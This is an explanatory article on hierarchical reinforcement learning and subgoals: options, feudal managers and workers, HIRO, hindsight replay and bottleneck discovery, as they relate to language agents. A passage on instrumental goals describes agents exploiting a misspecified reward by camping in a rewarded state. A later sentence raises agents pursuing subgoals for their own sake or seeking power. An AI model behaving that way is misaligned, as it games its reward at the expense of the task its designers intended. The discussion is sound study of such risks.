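# Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning and Subgoals in Language-Agent Planning

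## Subgoals, rewards and language agents: the background

Reinforcement learning studies agents that learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, agents break a long task into subgoals and learn to reach them. A subgoal is an intermediate condition that an agent tries to bring about on the way to its task's goal, such as having the key to a locked door. Hierarchical reinforcement learning developed in the 1990s through work on mazes, games and simulated robots. Language agents, which came much later, are language models that act in an environment over many turns by calling tools or issuing text commands. They too tend to divide their work into steps, often in plain writing. How far the older results apply to them is an open question.

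### A grid with a key and a door

In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) put a language model in a small maze on a 9-by-9 grid. The agent stands in one cell, a key lies in another, and a locked door blocks the way to the goal.

The *state* is everything that affects what can happen next, which here means the agent's position, whether it holds the key, and whether the door is open. Their grid has 39 walkable cells but 142 states, because the same cell counts as a different state once the agent has the key. An *action* is one move left, right, up or down, and a move into a wall or a locked door leaves the agent where it was. A *policy* is the agent's rule for behaviour, which assigns a probability to each action in each state. The *reward* is a number that the environment returns after an action. In DoorKey, a common version of the task, the agent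 earns no reward for picking up the key or opening the door, according to *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025). It earns a reward only at the goal, equal to 1 − 0.9 × t/t_max, where t is the number of steps it took and t_max is the number allowed. A fast success therefore earns a reward of nearly 1, and a success on the last allowed step earns 0.1.

The *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, gives less weight to later rewards. The agent's *return* is the discounted sum r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, and the *value function* gives the return the agent can expect from each state if it follows its policy. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, follows the standard practice of combining states, actions, rewards, transition probabilities and the discount factor into a *Markov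 decision process*. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The agent aims to find the policy with the highest expected return.

Suppose that reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, that γ is 0.9 and that the agent plays perfectly. In a cell eight moves from the goal, with the key in hand, the value is 0.9⁷, or about 0.48. In the same cell without the key, the detour makes it fourteen moves, so the value is 0.9¹³, or about 0.25. Neither state gives any reward, but holding the key nearly doubles the value. Much of the debate about subgoals concerns this difference between a state's reward and its value.

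### Why a late reward is hard to learn from

An *outcome reward* is given only for the final result of an episode, which is one complete attempt at the task. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use a key-and-door task to separate the two problems that such a reward creates. These are exploration, which means finding a successful route for the first time, and *credit assignment*, which means then working out which decisions along that route caused the success.

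Exploration is hard because an untrained agent moves more or less at random. If a solution takes twenty moves, the chance of following that exact route at random is one in 4²⁰, roughly one in a trillion. The real odds are better because longer episodes leave room for wandering, but the agent still has to do things in the right order. Some versions of the grid require separate actions to pick up the key and to use it. *Hardness in Markov Decision Processes* (2022) points out that in these versions the pick-up action has an effect in only a few states and the opening action in exactly one. Every episode returns zero until the first success, so until then the learner has no basis for preferring one move to another.

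Q-learning, a standard method, learns little from the first success. It revises its estimate for an action using the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, so the first success changes only the estimate for the last move. In the simplest version, each further success can pass some of that value back by about one move. The agent picks up the key near the start, so the estimate for that action improves only after many successes. Faster methods spread a reward over many steps at once. According to Pignatelli and colleagues, most of them treat closeness in time as a proxy for causation, which favours the last few steps in the corridor over the pick-up that made them possible. The value of the pick-up also depends on later behaviour, because a key is useless under a policy that never goes to the door.

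Subgoals may help with both problems. Klissarov and colleagues argue that an agent can aim at nearer targets, which it will reach sooner, and can assign credit across a handful of segments instead of hundreds of single moves. They caution that dividing a task in a way that suits it poorly can slow learning.

### How a language agent fits the scheme

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) models this as a Markov decision process. The state is the text so far, the action is the choice of the next token from a vocabulary of 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, and the transition appends that token to the text. This formulation is almost sufficient for a single answer to a mathematics question.

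An agent that uses tools needs a second level of description. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, defines the action as the model's complete response in one *turn*. The environment then returns a web page, a test result or an error message. In a text game described in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, the agent writes "go south" and then reads that it is standing in front of a garden. Any reward for the turn is assigned to its last token, because the game responds only to a finished command.

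The state is harder to define. *AgentRL* (2025) treats it as the environment's own state together with the text accumulated in the model's context. The model reads only the text. A file it has never opened is part of the environment's state and may determine whether the task succeeds, but it isn't in the context, so researchers describe most such tasks as *partially observable*. The information available to the model also depends on its *harness*, the software that runs its tools, stores its plan and manages its context. Okcu and colleagues designed their grid to avoid these complications by showing the model the whole maze at every step and none of its earlier moves.

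Episodes are also far longer than in a maze. According to Zhang, they last from 10 to more than 100 turns and routinely run to 100,000 to 500,000 tokens or more, usually with a single success-or-failure signal at the end. In one set-up on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens.

### What pretraining supplies and what reward adds

Language agents begin with *pretraining*, in which a model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, mostly written by people. Without it, they would start by producing random tokens, and outcome rewards on tasks this long would teach them nothing. Developers commonly follow pretraining with training on human preferences. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes this training as a single-step decision process, with one response and one score. Reinforcement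 learning on task outcomes comes after this and spans many turns.

These stages differ greatly in how much a model can learn from each token. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) estimates that a token of pretraining text carries at most about 16 bits of information, and about 3 bits once the model predicts well. A pass-or-fail verdict carries at most one bit per episode, or at most 0.0001 bits per token in an episode of 10,000 tokens. As the essay notes, partial scores could raise the second figure, and much of the text on the internet is hardly worth learning. Even so, the gap is large enough that a language agent probably gets most of its knowledge of keys, doors and sensible task order from pretraining, while outcome rewards mainly adjust how it uses that knowledge.

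The adjustment usually takes the form of a *policy gradient*. The training algorithm lets the model act, scores the result, and shifts the network's weights so that actions which did better than expected become more likely and the others less so. "Better than expected" has an exact meaning, the *advantage*: the return expected after taking an action in a state, minus the value of that state. Older methods train a second network to estimate the value. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper alternative, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which replaces the second network with a comparison among attempts at the same task. It works as follows:

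1. The model produces a group of outputs for one question, and a scoring rule or reward model gives each output a reward.
2. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each output's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is that output's advantage.
3. Every token in an output receives the same advantage. The update raises or lowers the probability of those tokens accordingly, with a limit on the size of each change and a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model.

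For example, if four of the sixteen outputs in a group succeed, and each success gets a reward of 1 and each failure 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each token of a successful output then gets an advantage of about +1.73, and each token of a failed one gets about −0.58.

The Chinese company DeepSeek used groups of this size in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It applied GRPO to a pretrained model, rewarding only correct answers and a required format, and did not constrain the content of the reasoning. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model learned to check its work and try other approaches, although neither was rewarded directly.

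GRPO still faces the classical problems of exploration and credit assignment, though pretraining has made exploration milder. If all outputs in a group earn the same reward, as *RePO* (2025) observes, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. A model that solves a task one time in a hundred will fail all sixteen attempts in about 85% of groups. *FIPO* (2026) stresses that GRPO also gives each step the same share of credit regardless of its contribution. In a successful episode, the turn in which an agent finds the key counts as much as the turn in which it walks into a wall. The difference can still emerge over many episodes, because the agent finds the key in every success and in only some failures, but the signal is noisy and gets noisier as episodes get longer. Zhang calls uniform credit a crude approximation that nonetheless works for shorter episodes. He also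 proves that a record of text, action and outcome may not show even whether an action helped or hurt, if it omits a factor that influenced both the action and the outcome. In October 2026, *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) still listed reliable credit for intermediate actions as a central challenge for language agents.

### Three things called a subgoal

Researchers use the word "subgoal" for at least three things, and evidence about one of them is often weak evidence about the others.

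A *written subgoal* is one that a language agent states in text, such as a plan step or an item on a task list. In *HiPER* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the agent decides every turn whether to keep or switch its current subgoal, writes the subgoal out, and then gives an action. Written subgoals are easy to collect and count, but they don't necessarily steer the actions that follow.

An *implicit subgoal* shows in a network's behaviour or activations without being stated. Peng and colleagues examined successful runs by agents with no subgoal field and saw long sequences fall into segments, such as finding a cup, cleaning it and putting it in a cabinet. This is suggestive, but the task itself has those stages, so any agent that succeeds will appear to follow them. Activations offer more direct evidence. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model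 Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers called probes to read plans of several moves from a model's activations. A probe can show that information is present without showing that the network uses it. Okcu and colleagues edited activations in their grid and gained only limited control over the agent's moves.

In the third sense, a subgoal is a state that the agent values more highly than the states around it. In classical work this can be literal, since many algorithms store a value for each state, and some build the subgoal into the agent as an option (a temporally extended action) or as the input to a goal-conditioned policy. A language agent trained with GRPO has no separate value network to inspect, so Okcu and colleagues inferred the state values that would best explain the agent's choices. These estimates are still a rough measure of what the agent values.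 They predicted 29.2% of unseen actions before the model reasoned and 45.2% afterwards, where random guessing among four moves would get 25%.

The same experiments are a reason to distinguish the model's written reasoning from its internal state. The researchers interrupted the model's reasoning at many points and forced it to choose a move. In 99.87% of the 753 decisions where the reasoning also contained an explicit commitment, the forced choice settled before the written one, by a median of 523 tokens. These were single moves in a maze, and the results may well differ for a longer plan, such as one for a week of programming.

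### Instrumental and terminal goals

An *instrumental* goal is valued only because it helps to reach something else, while a *terminal* goal is valued for itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) illustrates the difference with Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and want to be healthy. An assistant that sees only her choice cannot tell which, but the first case calls for more vegetables and the second for a healthier ice cream.

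In reinforcement learning, the true reward expresses terminal goals, while a state that gives no reward itself but leads to reward has instrumental value, such as holding the key in the maze. Suppose a designer tries to speed up learning by rewarding the agent with 0.2 for every step on which it holds the key, with γ still at 0.9 and no limit on steps. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Standing still with the key gives a discounted return of 0.2 + 0.18 + 0.162 + …, which sums to 2, so the best policy under the new reward is to pick up the key and never open the door.

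Marklund and colleagues prove a result of this kind for an environment with three states. The agent usually waits a long time in a common state, with a reward of 0, before it can pass through an instrumental state, with a reward of −1, to a terminal goal, which gives a large reward M and sends it back to the start. If the reward function credits the instrumental state with even M/20, the agent maximizes that function by staying there forever, which is the worst it can do under the true reward. The theorem covers only this environment, but Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble wherever the rewarding states are hard to revisit and the useful but unrewarding ones are easy to stay in. They also show that the error can arise without a careless designer, because a standard method of learning rewards from human choices treats what people choose as a means as if they wanted it for its own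 sake.

### What the classical results might predict

Results about learned subgoals in reinforcement learning may apply to language agents, since both kinds of agent face the same formal problem, a long sequence of decisions with a reward at the end, and developers now train language agents with direct descendants of the classical algorithms. But language agents are also pretrained on human writing, which often mentions keys and doors, so a language agent can write "get the key" on its first attempt at a maze, before it has received any reward. Classical agents usually have to discover that the key matters. Theorems about how reward produces subgoals may therefore have little bearing on an agent that already has subgoals from pretraining.

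The answer may differ from one result to another. Some results concern the task itself, such as which states most successful routes pass through, and these could hold for any competent agent, wherever its subgoals came from. Results about the speed of learning look less likely to carry over, because they depend heavily on what the agent knows at the start. Claims about whether a subgoal learned on one task will be useful on another are doubtful for the same reason. The predictions that matter most for safety are that an agent may come to pursue a subgoal for its own sake, or may seek power as a means to whatever its final goal is. Power here means a position from which the agent could achieve many different goals. Pretraining could supply the subgoal in either case, but whether the agent keeps pursuing it would still depend partly on which behaviour the reward reinforced.

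## Three ways to represent a subgoal: options, managers and goal-conditioned policies

Most classical results about subgoals concern one of three common ways of building them into an agent. An *option* turns the pursuit of a subgoal into a single long action that the agent can choose. *Feudal* designs split the agent into a manager, which sets subgoals, and a worker, which carries them out. A *goal-conditioned policy* takes the subgoal as an input alongside the state. Klissarov and colleagues consider the ideas behind these methods closely aligned, but the three methods differ in what chooses a subgoal, what earns a reward and what ends the subgoal, so a result that holds for one may fail for another.

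### Options

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, looked for the smallest change to the standard theory that would let an agent choose courses of action lasting many steps. Their answer was the option, which has three parts:

- The *initiation set* I contains the states in which the agent may start the option.
- The *policy* π gives the probability of each action while the option runs.
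- The *termination condition* β gives, for each state, the probability that the option ends there.

In their example, an option for opening a door can start only where there is a door. Its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and the option ends once the door is open. An ordinary action also counts as an option, one that always ends after a single step, so the agent can choose between single actions and longer courses of action. It makes this choice using a *policy over options*.

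This triple doesn't include a subgoal, so Sutton and colleagues add one by giving a subgoal value to each state in which the option may end. For an option that leads to a particular doorway, that doorway might get a value of 1 and every other state outside the room a value of 0. The agent then trains π to maximize the reward collected before the option ends plus the subgoal value of the state where it ends. Sutton and colleagues assume that someone supplies these values. Later methods, such as option-critic, learn options from the task's reward.

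If β depends only on the current state, an option can't time out after fifty steps, because the state doesn't record how long the option has been running. Sutton and colleagues therefore also allow *semi-Markov* options, whose policy and termination condition may depend on everything that has happened since the option began, but on nothing earlier.

Their first theorem concerns an agent that chooses only among a fixed set of options and runs each one to its end. Its choices form a *semi-Markov decision process*, which is a Markov decision process whose actions take varying amounts of time. The proof is short. Once the agent starts an option in some state, the probabilities of where it ends, how long it takes and what reward it collects depend only on that state and that option. Standard methods of learning and planning therefore work on options too, with one change to the *Bellman equation*,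 which expresses the value of a choice through the value of what follows it. For an option o that starts in state s, runs for k steps and ends in state s′, the best achievable value is

Q(s, o) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏ max Q(s′, o′) ]

where E is the expected value and the maximum runs over the options o′ available in s′. For a single action the last term would carry a discount of γ. Here the discount is γᵏ, because k steps have passed.

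Consider a corridor of eleven cells, numbered 0 to 10. The agent starts in cell 0 and there is a doorway in cell 6. Moving into cell 10 earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and γ is 0.9. The agent has two options. "Go to the doorway" can start in cells 0 to 5, moves right and ends in cell 6. "Go to the goal" can start in cells 6 to 9, moves right and ends in cell 10. The values work out backwards from the goal:

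1. From cell 6, "go to the goal" takes four moves and earns the reward on the fourth, so its value is 0.9³, or 0.729.
2. From cell 0, "go to the doorway" takes six moves and earns nothing on the way, so its value is 0.9⁶ × 0.729, or about 0.387.

A flat policy that makes the same ten moves has the same value, 0.9⁹. If the equation used γ in place of γ⁶, the second value would be 0.656, and the agent would discount a six-step walk no more than a single step. When the duration varies, the equation averages over the possible discounts. If "go to the doorway" took six moves half the time and eight moves the other half, the equation would multiply the later value by (0.9⁶ + 0.9⁸)/2, or about 0.481.

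The corridor also shows how options can shorten credit assignment. With simple Q-learning, a flat learner needs ten successes before its first move gains any value. A learner with the two options needs two, since each success passes value back by a whole option. Sutton and colleagues found something similar when planning in a grid of four rooms joined by hallways. With single moves, correct values spread outwards from the goal by one cell per round. With options that led to the hallways, every state had an accurate value after two rounds. But when they put the goal in the middle of a room, the agent also needed its ordinary moves, because the hallway options alone couldn't reach the goal.

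An agent can also learn about an option it isn't running. When it moves right from cell 3, it makes the same move "go to the doorway" would have made, so the experience is evidence about that option too. Sutton and colleagues update every option whose policy would have produced the same action. They prove that the estimates converge to the correct values if the options' policies are deterministic and depend only on the current state, and if the agent keeps trying every action in every state. In the four rooms, an agent learned the values of the hallway options without ever selecting them.

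### Commitment and interruption

The theorem about semi-Markov decision processes assumes that the agent follows each option until the termination condition ends it. Klissarov and colleagues call this *call-and-return* execution. It can be wasteful. Suppose a side passage in cell 3 leads to the goal in four moves, and the option for taking it can start only in that cell. An agent that began "go to the doorway" in cell 0 walks past the passage because it cannot choose another option until cell 6.

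*Interruption* lets the agent reconsider its current option at every step. The agent compares the value of continuing to the value of choosing again, and it stops the option if continuing is worth less. In cell 3, continuing to the doorway is worth 0.9³ × 0.729, or about 0.531, while the side passage is worth 0.729. The agent therefore takes the side passage and reaches the goal in seven moves instead of ten, which raises the value of its starting position from 0.387 to 0.531.

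Sutton and colleagues prove that interrupting in this way never lowers the value of any state, and raises the value of every state from which the agent has some chance of interrupting. If the agent interrupts one option and then goes back to finishing every option, it does at least as well as before, because it interrupts only where choosing again is worth more than continuing. The same reasoning applies to each later option, so the result holds when the agent interrupts throughout.

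They tried this on a navigation task in which each option leads straight to one of seven landmarks. The committed agent walked from landmark to landmark and took 600 steps. With interruption, it cut the corners and took 474. The best possible route, with free movement in any direction, took 425. Interruption needed almost no extra computation, because the agent had already computed the values when planning the committed route.

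At the extreme, an agent might switch options at every step. The options would still be useful, because they make it much quicker to compute the values the agent uses to decide on each switch.

The proof assumes that those values are correct. An agent with poor estimates may keep dropping good options for ones that merely look better. Reconsidering also takes computation. Klissarov and colleagues describe a trade-off: frequent deliberation makes an agent more responsive, while longer commitment spreads the computation for each decision over more steps. They give the length of a language model's reasoning as an example of this computation.

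### Managers and workers

An option's subgoal value defines what the agent should aim for, but the options framework doesn't specify which part of the agent should issue subgoals and which should earn rewards for reaching them. Dayan and Hinton had already proposed one arrangement, modelled on a fiefdom, in *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (1992). Managers give commands to the level below them, and only the lowest level acts in the world. The scheme has two rules.

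Under *reward hiding*, a manager rewards its worker for carrying out the command, whether or not this helps with the manager's own task. Suppose the manager in the corridor commands "go left" when the goal lies to the right. The worker earns a reward for going left and nothing for going right, even if it reaches the goal. The worker can therefore become good at moving around before the agent has ever solved the task, even when some of the commands it learns from are mistaken.

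Under *information hiding*, each level has only the information it needs. The manager observes the environment at the coarse scale of its own commands, and the worker has no access to the manager's task.

Dayan and Hinton tested the scheme in a maze. They divided it into quarters, divided each quarter into quarters, and so on, with a manager for each region. A manager could command a move north, south, east or west into a neighbouring region, or a search for the goal within the current one. The command became part of the worker's state, and control returned to the manager when the agent entered another region that the manager could distinguish. A manager updated its estimates only if the levels below had carried out its command, since otherwise it would have learned from an outcome that the command hadn't caused. The workers learned what each command meant only from the rewards that followed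 it.

In a maze of 32 by 32 squares, the feudal agent was at first slower than ordinary Q-learning, partly because it wasted moves on impossible commands. It then became much faster, and the same thing happened after Dayan and Hinton moved the goal. They made little effort to tune either method and advised care in interpreting the results. They also identified two drawbacks. A worker has to learn to satisfy every command it might receive, including commands useless for the task. The manager also works with less detail, so it may be unable to distinguish situations that lead to different outcomes, which can make the problem insoluble.

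The designers of the maze task could divide its map into quarters, but most tasks have no such map. *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues, 2017) adapted the scheme to Atari games, where the agent sees only the screen. Its Manager and Worker are two parts of one neural network. The Manager converts the screen into a list of numbers, its own learned description of the state, and outputs a direction in which that description should change over the next ten steps. The Worker earns an extra reward based on the cosine of the angle between the actual change and that direction, which is 1 for a perfect match and −1 for the opposite direction.

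The Manager learns only from the game's reward. When the agent does better than expected, training shifts the Manager's output towards the direction in which the state actually moved, and when the agent does worse, away from it. Vezhnevets and colleagues kept the Worker's training signal from reaching the Manager because training the whole network as one piece could have turned the Manager's output into an internal quantity with no meaning as a subgoal. They also designed the connection between the two so that the Worker could not learn to ignore the Manager's output.

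They relaxed reward hiding, however, and trained the Worker on the game's reward plus a weighted reward for following the Manager's directions. A version with strict reward hiding did worse than the full system but better than the other variants in that comparison. On Montezuma's Revenge, a game with very sparse rewards, the full system cleared the first room in under 200 million training steps, while a standard recurrent network needed more than 300 million. Some of the subgoals the Manager learned were at recognizable places, such as the ladder and the key. The standard network did better on Seaquest, Breakout and Alien.

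### When the worker keeps changing

The next year, Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018) presented a simpler feudal design called HIRO in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* and tested it on a simulated four-legged robot. Every few steps, the manager outputs a subgoal as a desired change in the positions of the robot's body and limbs. At each step, the worker's reward is minus the remaining distance to the target. For example, if the robot stands at position 2 on a line and the subgoal is +5, the target is position 7. If the robot moves to position 3, the worker's reward is −4 and the subgoal becomes +4, so the target stays at 7. Because these subgoals use raw positions, the worker gets a meaningful reward even before the manager has learned anything.

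HIRO also reuses old experience, which reduces the amount of new experience it needs but creates a problem peculiar to hierarchies. Suppose that early in training the manager commands +5, the worker moves only 1, and the agent stores the episode. Later the worker improves, and the same command now moves the robot by 5. The stored episode is still an accurate record of what happened, but it no longer shows how the worker responds to +5, so a manager that trains on it will underestimate what the worker can do.

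HIRO addresses this by *relabeling* the command. It keeps the old actions and looks for the command that would make the current worker most likely to take them, which in the example would be close to +1. It compares ten candidates: the original command, the change in position that actually occurred, and eight random variations on that change. It then trains the manager as if the manager had issued the best of these.

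After 10 million steps of training, HIRO succeeded in 99% of attempts at a maze, 92% at a task that required pushing a block out of the way, and 66% at one that required pushing a block into a chasm and walking across. A flat policy made almost no progress. A version with the main features of FeUdal Networks scored zero on all three, although Nachum and colleagues built it themselves because the original code wasn't public. Training without relabelling worked surprisingly well on the easier tasks but did clearly worse on the two with blocks.

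Relabelling is still an approximation. It selects the command that would reproduce the old actions in the old sequence of states. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) observes that the present worker usually won't repeat the first old action exactly, so it may never visit the later states in the record, and the error accumulates. Nachum and colleagues saw a sign of this on a simple apple-gathering task, where they did better by training the worker first and then freezing it, which removes the problem. The same approach did worse on the harder navigation tasks, where the worker had to keep learning as the robot reached new places.

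### Goals as inputs

HIRO's worker is a goal-conditioned policy because it takes the subgoal as an input, but such policies don't need a manager. An ordinary value function V(s) covers one fixed task. In *Universal Value Function Approximators*, Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015) trained a single function V(s, g) that estimates the return from state s when the goal is g. They learned one set of numbers to describe each state and another to describe each goal, so that experience with one goal improves the estimates for similar goals. In the corridor, an agent that has learned to reach cells 5 and 7 should be able to estimate fairly well how to reach cell 6. Separate options don't share experience in this way unless a designer arranges it.

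A goal-conditioned policy does much of what an option does. In the 2026 lecture slides *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Luo counts it as hierarchical because a subgoal leads to behaviour that lasts until the agent reaches that subgoal, which implies a termination condition.

Here again, the problem is that the agent learns nothing from failure. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) compare this to a hockey player whose shot passes to the right of the net. A standard algorithm would learn only that the shot failed, while a person might also notice that it would have scored if the net had been further to the right. Their method lets the algorithm learn this too by storing each episode twice, once with the goal the agent was pursuing and once with a goal it achieved.

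For example, suppose that the agent in the corridor has cell 10 as its goal, wanders for five moves and stops in cell 3. The reward is −1 for every move that leaves the goal unmet and 0 for a move that achieves it. Only the goal and the rewards differ between the two stored versions:

| Move | Reward if the goal is cell 10 | Reward if the goal is cell 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 → 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 → 2 | −1 | −1 |
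| 2 → 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 → 2 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 → 3 | −1 | 0 |

The agent can't learn from the first version which moves are better. The second contains a success, so the agent can learn that moving right from cell 2 leads to cell 3. It builds on this in later episodes, and the goals it reaches by accident tend to get harder as it improves.

The substitution is valid because the goal affects which actions the agent takes but not how the environment responds to them. The method also requires a way to find, for any state, a goal which that state satisfies. Andrychowicz and colleagues tested the method on a puzzle in which each action flips one bit in a row and the goal is a random pattern. Their agent could solve rows of up to 13 bits without relabelling, but with it the agent easily solved rows of 50, which have about 10¹⁵ possible patterns.

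The simplest version relabels with the final state, as in the table. According to *Generalized Back-Stepping Experience Replay in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2024), the most widely cited variant picks a random state from later in the same episode. *GCHR* (2025) still builds on both. The 2024 paper also describes the method's main limit, that it can't produce experience the agent never had. If the real goal is far from the start, the chance of reaching it through exploration falls exponentially with distance, and the agent keeps learning about places near the start.

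HIRO and hindsight replay both rewrite the goal in old records. Hindsight replay substitutes a goal that the old actions achieved, while HIRO substitutes one that would make the current worker repeat those actions. For a perfect worker the two goals would often coincide, which is presumably why HIRO includes the actual change in position among its candidates. Nachum and colleagues also tried relabelling the worker's experience with random goals. This sped up early training, but performance soon levelled off. They suspected that the worker had to learn to reach almost any conceivable goal instead of the ones the manager set, which is close to the problem that Dayan and Hinton had identified.

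### The match with language agents

The designs differ most clearly in who chooses the subgoal, who earns a reward for it and who decides when it ends. The last row describes a language agent that keeps a written plan and trains on outcome rewards.

| Design | Who chooses the subgoal | What earns a reward | Who or what ends the subgoal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options | The policy over options | The task, plus a subgoal value if a designer adds one | The termination condition, or a comparison of values |
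| Feudal learning (Dayan and Hinton) | The manager | For the worker, obeying the command | A change of region at the manager's level |
| FeUdal Networks | The Manager | For the Worker, the task and following the direction | A fixed horizon of ten steps |
| HIRO | The manager | For the worker, closeness to the target | A fixed number of steps |
| Goal-conditioned policy with hindsight replay | The environment or the experimenter | Meeting the goal, or a substitute goal in hindsight | A test of whether the goal holds, or the end of the episode |
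| Language agent | The model, in writing | The final outcome of the task | The model, by moving on or marking the step as done |

Of the three representations, a goal-conditioned policy most closely matches how a language agent uses subgoals. When the agent writes "find the function that parses dates", the sentence stays in its context and is part of the input to every later action, like the goal g in a goal-conditioned policy. Klissarov and colleagues list natural language among the ways to identify an option. They also argue that the algorithm, not the architecture, makes learning hierarchical, so one network can serve as both manager and worker. Some harnesses separate the two roles by giving a written instruction to a second copy of the model with an empty context. This is closer to the feudal scheme because the second copy receives little information beyond that instruction.

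An ordinary language agent differs most from a feudal one in how it is rewarded. Under outcome rewards, an agent that completes four steps of its plan and fails the fifth gets the same reward as one that achieved nothing, whereas a feudal worker would be rewarded for each of the four. Language agents trained on outcome rewards therefore can't learn from failed episodes the way a feudal worker does, though pretraining makes this less necessary. Because their training never rewards the subgoal itself, they also lack the clearest route by which a feudal agent might come to value a subgoal regardless of the task.

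A language agent can revise its plan at any turn, which resembles interrupting an option. But it does so by generating text, usually without explicitly estimating the value of continuing or switching. The guarantee that interruption never does harm depends on comparing those two values correctly, so it does not ensure that a language agent's changes of plan are improvements. HiPER, by Peng and colleagues, is closer to the classical scheme because it makes keeping or switching a subgoal an explicit decision.

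Language agents also have an open vocabulary. They can write any subgoal, and may word the same one differently each time. The maximum in the Bellman equation, however, runs over a known set of options, and a learner improves its estimates by trying the same option many times. Hindsight relabelling also needs a clear test of whether a subgoal was reached, which some of a language agent's subgoals lack. A program can check whether a robot is at position 7 or whether a file exists, but it can't easily check whether an agent has managed to "understand how the module works". But the words already have a meaning when training starts, whereas Dayan and Hinton's workers had to learn from rewards what "north" meant.

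The amount of history the agent can see also differs. An option may depend on what has happened since it began, and a feudal worker sees only its own command. A language agent usually has the whole transcript in its context, including the final goal and every abandoned plan, so how it carries out a step may depend on events from long before that step began. The theorem about semi-Markov decision processes then fails unless the state includes the entire transcript, in which case the agent hardly ever visits the same state twice. Dayan and Hinton foresaw part of this, noting that a worker that knew the larger task could sometimes do better by bypassing its manager, but that giving every worker this knowledge would make each worker's problem as large as the whole. The transcript also complicates hindsight relabelling. Replacing the goal in a stored episode is harmless in a corridor, but a language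 agent's earlier messages may discuss the old goal and would no longer make sense with the new one.

Finally, a language model doesn't have to follow the plan it writes. Choosing an option fixes the policy that the agent follows until the option ends or the agent interrupts it, and Vezhnevets and colleagues built their network so that the Manager's output always affects the Worker's actions. But a language model can write "run the tests first" and then edit a file, and outcome rewards don't penalize the mismatch if the task succeeds anyway. A written subgoal may therefore affect the model's actions, or it may only describe actions that the model would have taken without it. One way to tell is to change only the written subgoal in the context and see whether the next actions change.

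## How algorithms discover subgoals

Sutton and colleagues chose the hallways in their four-room grid as subgoals by hand, and Dayan and Hinton divided their maze the same way. Discovery methods are designed to compute subgoals instead. Some start from a record of successful attempts, some from a map of which states lead to which, and some from the reward alone.

The algorithms are easier to compare on a small example. Two rooms contain four states each, and the agent can move between any two states in the same room in one step. A ninth state, the door, is one step from all eight and is the only way between the rooms. The eight room states form 28 pairs. Twelve pairs share a room and are one step apart. The other 16 are in different rooms, and the only shortest path between them is the two-step route through the door. No other state lies partway along a shortest path. Some of the algorithms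 pick something other than the door as a subgoal, although most people would probably pick the door.

### Bottlenecks

A *bottleneck state* is one that many efficient routes between other states pass through. In 2001, McGovern and Barto proposed a way to find such states from past attempts, each marked as a success or a failure. Their method looks for states that the agent visits often when it succeeds and rarely when it fails. If the agent starts in the left room and the goal is in the right one, every success passes through the door, while many failures never leave the left room.

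The method works only after the agent has solved the task at least once, and usually many times. Şimşek and Barto (2008) point out in *Skill characterization based on betweenness* that it also can't find bottlenecks that aren't on the way to the current goal. If the start and the goal are both in the left room, nothing in the successful runs distinguishes the door, however useful it would be for the next task.

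Menache, Mannor and Shimkin (2002), in *Q-Cut*, used the agent's failures as well, by treating all its experience as a map:

1. The agent records its moves and turns the record into a graph, with a node for each state and an arrow for each move it has observed.
2. It gives each arrow a capacity, equal to the share of its visits to the first state that led directly to the second.
3. It picks a source and a target, such as the start and the goal, and computes the *minimum cut*. This is the set of arrows with the smallest total capacity whose removal leaves no route from source to target.
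4. It scores the cut by multiplying the numbers of states on the two sides and dividing by the number of arrows between them. A high score means that a few links separate two large regions.
5. If the score is high enough, the states at the far ends of the cut arrows become subgoals. The agent learns an option for reaching each of them by replaying its stored experience with an artificial reward at the subgoal.

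In a two-room maze, Q-Cut noticeably improved the agent's performance within two or three episodes, while McGovern and Barto's method had needed about 25. A passage can appear in the minimum cut after only a few visits, but visit counts take much longer to distinguish it from the frequently visited states around it. The agent must choose a sensible source and target for the cut, and a single cut across a large map may miss most of the bottlenecks. Menache and colleagues therefore added a version that splits the map at each bottleneck and searches the pieces separately. In a six-room maze, this version found its first bottleneck halfway through the first episode on average.

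Another weakness is that the method selects subgoals at low-capacity connections, so it can miss a state that is essential to many routes but has many links. In the small example, suppose the agent has explored by moving at random. It leaves the door by each of eight exits equally often, so the four arrows from the door into the right room have a capacity of 1/8 each, or 0.5 in total. The four arrows from the left room to the door have a capacity of 1/4 each, or 1 in total. The minimum cut therefore falls just beyond the door, and the method selects all four states of the right room as subgoals instead of the door. The problem hardly matters in an ordinary grid, where a doorway has one neighbour on each side.

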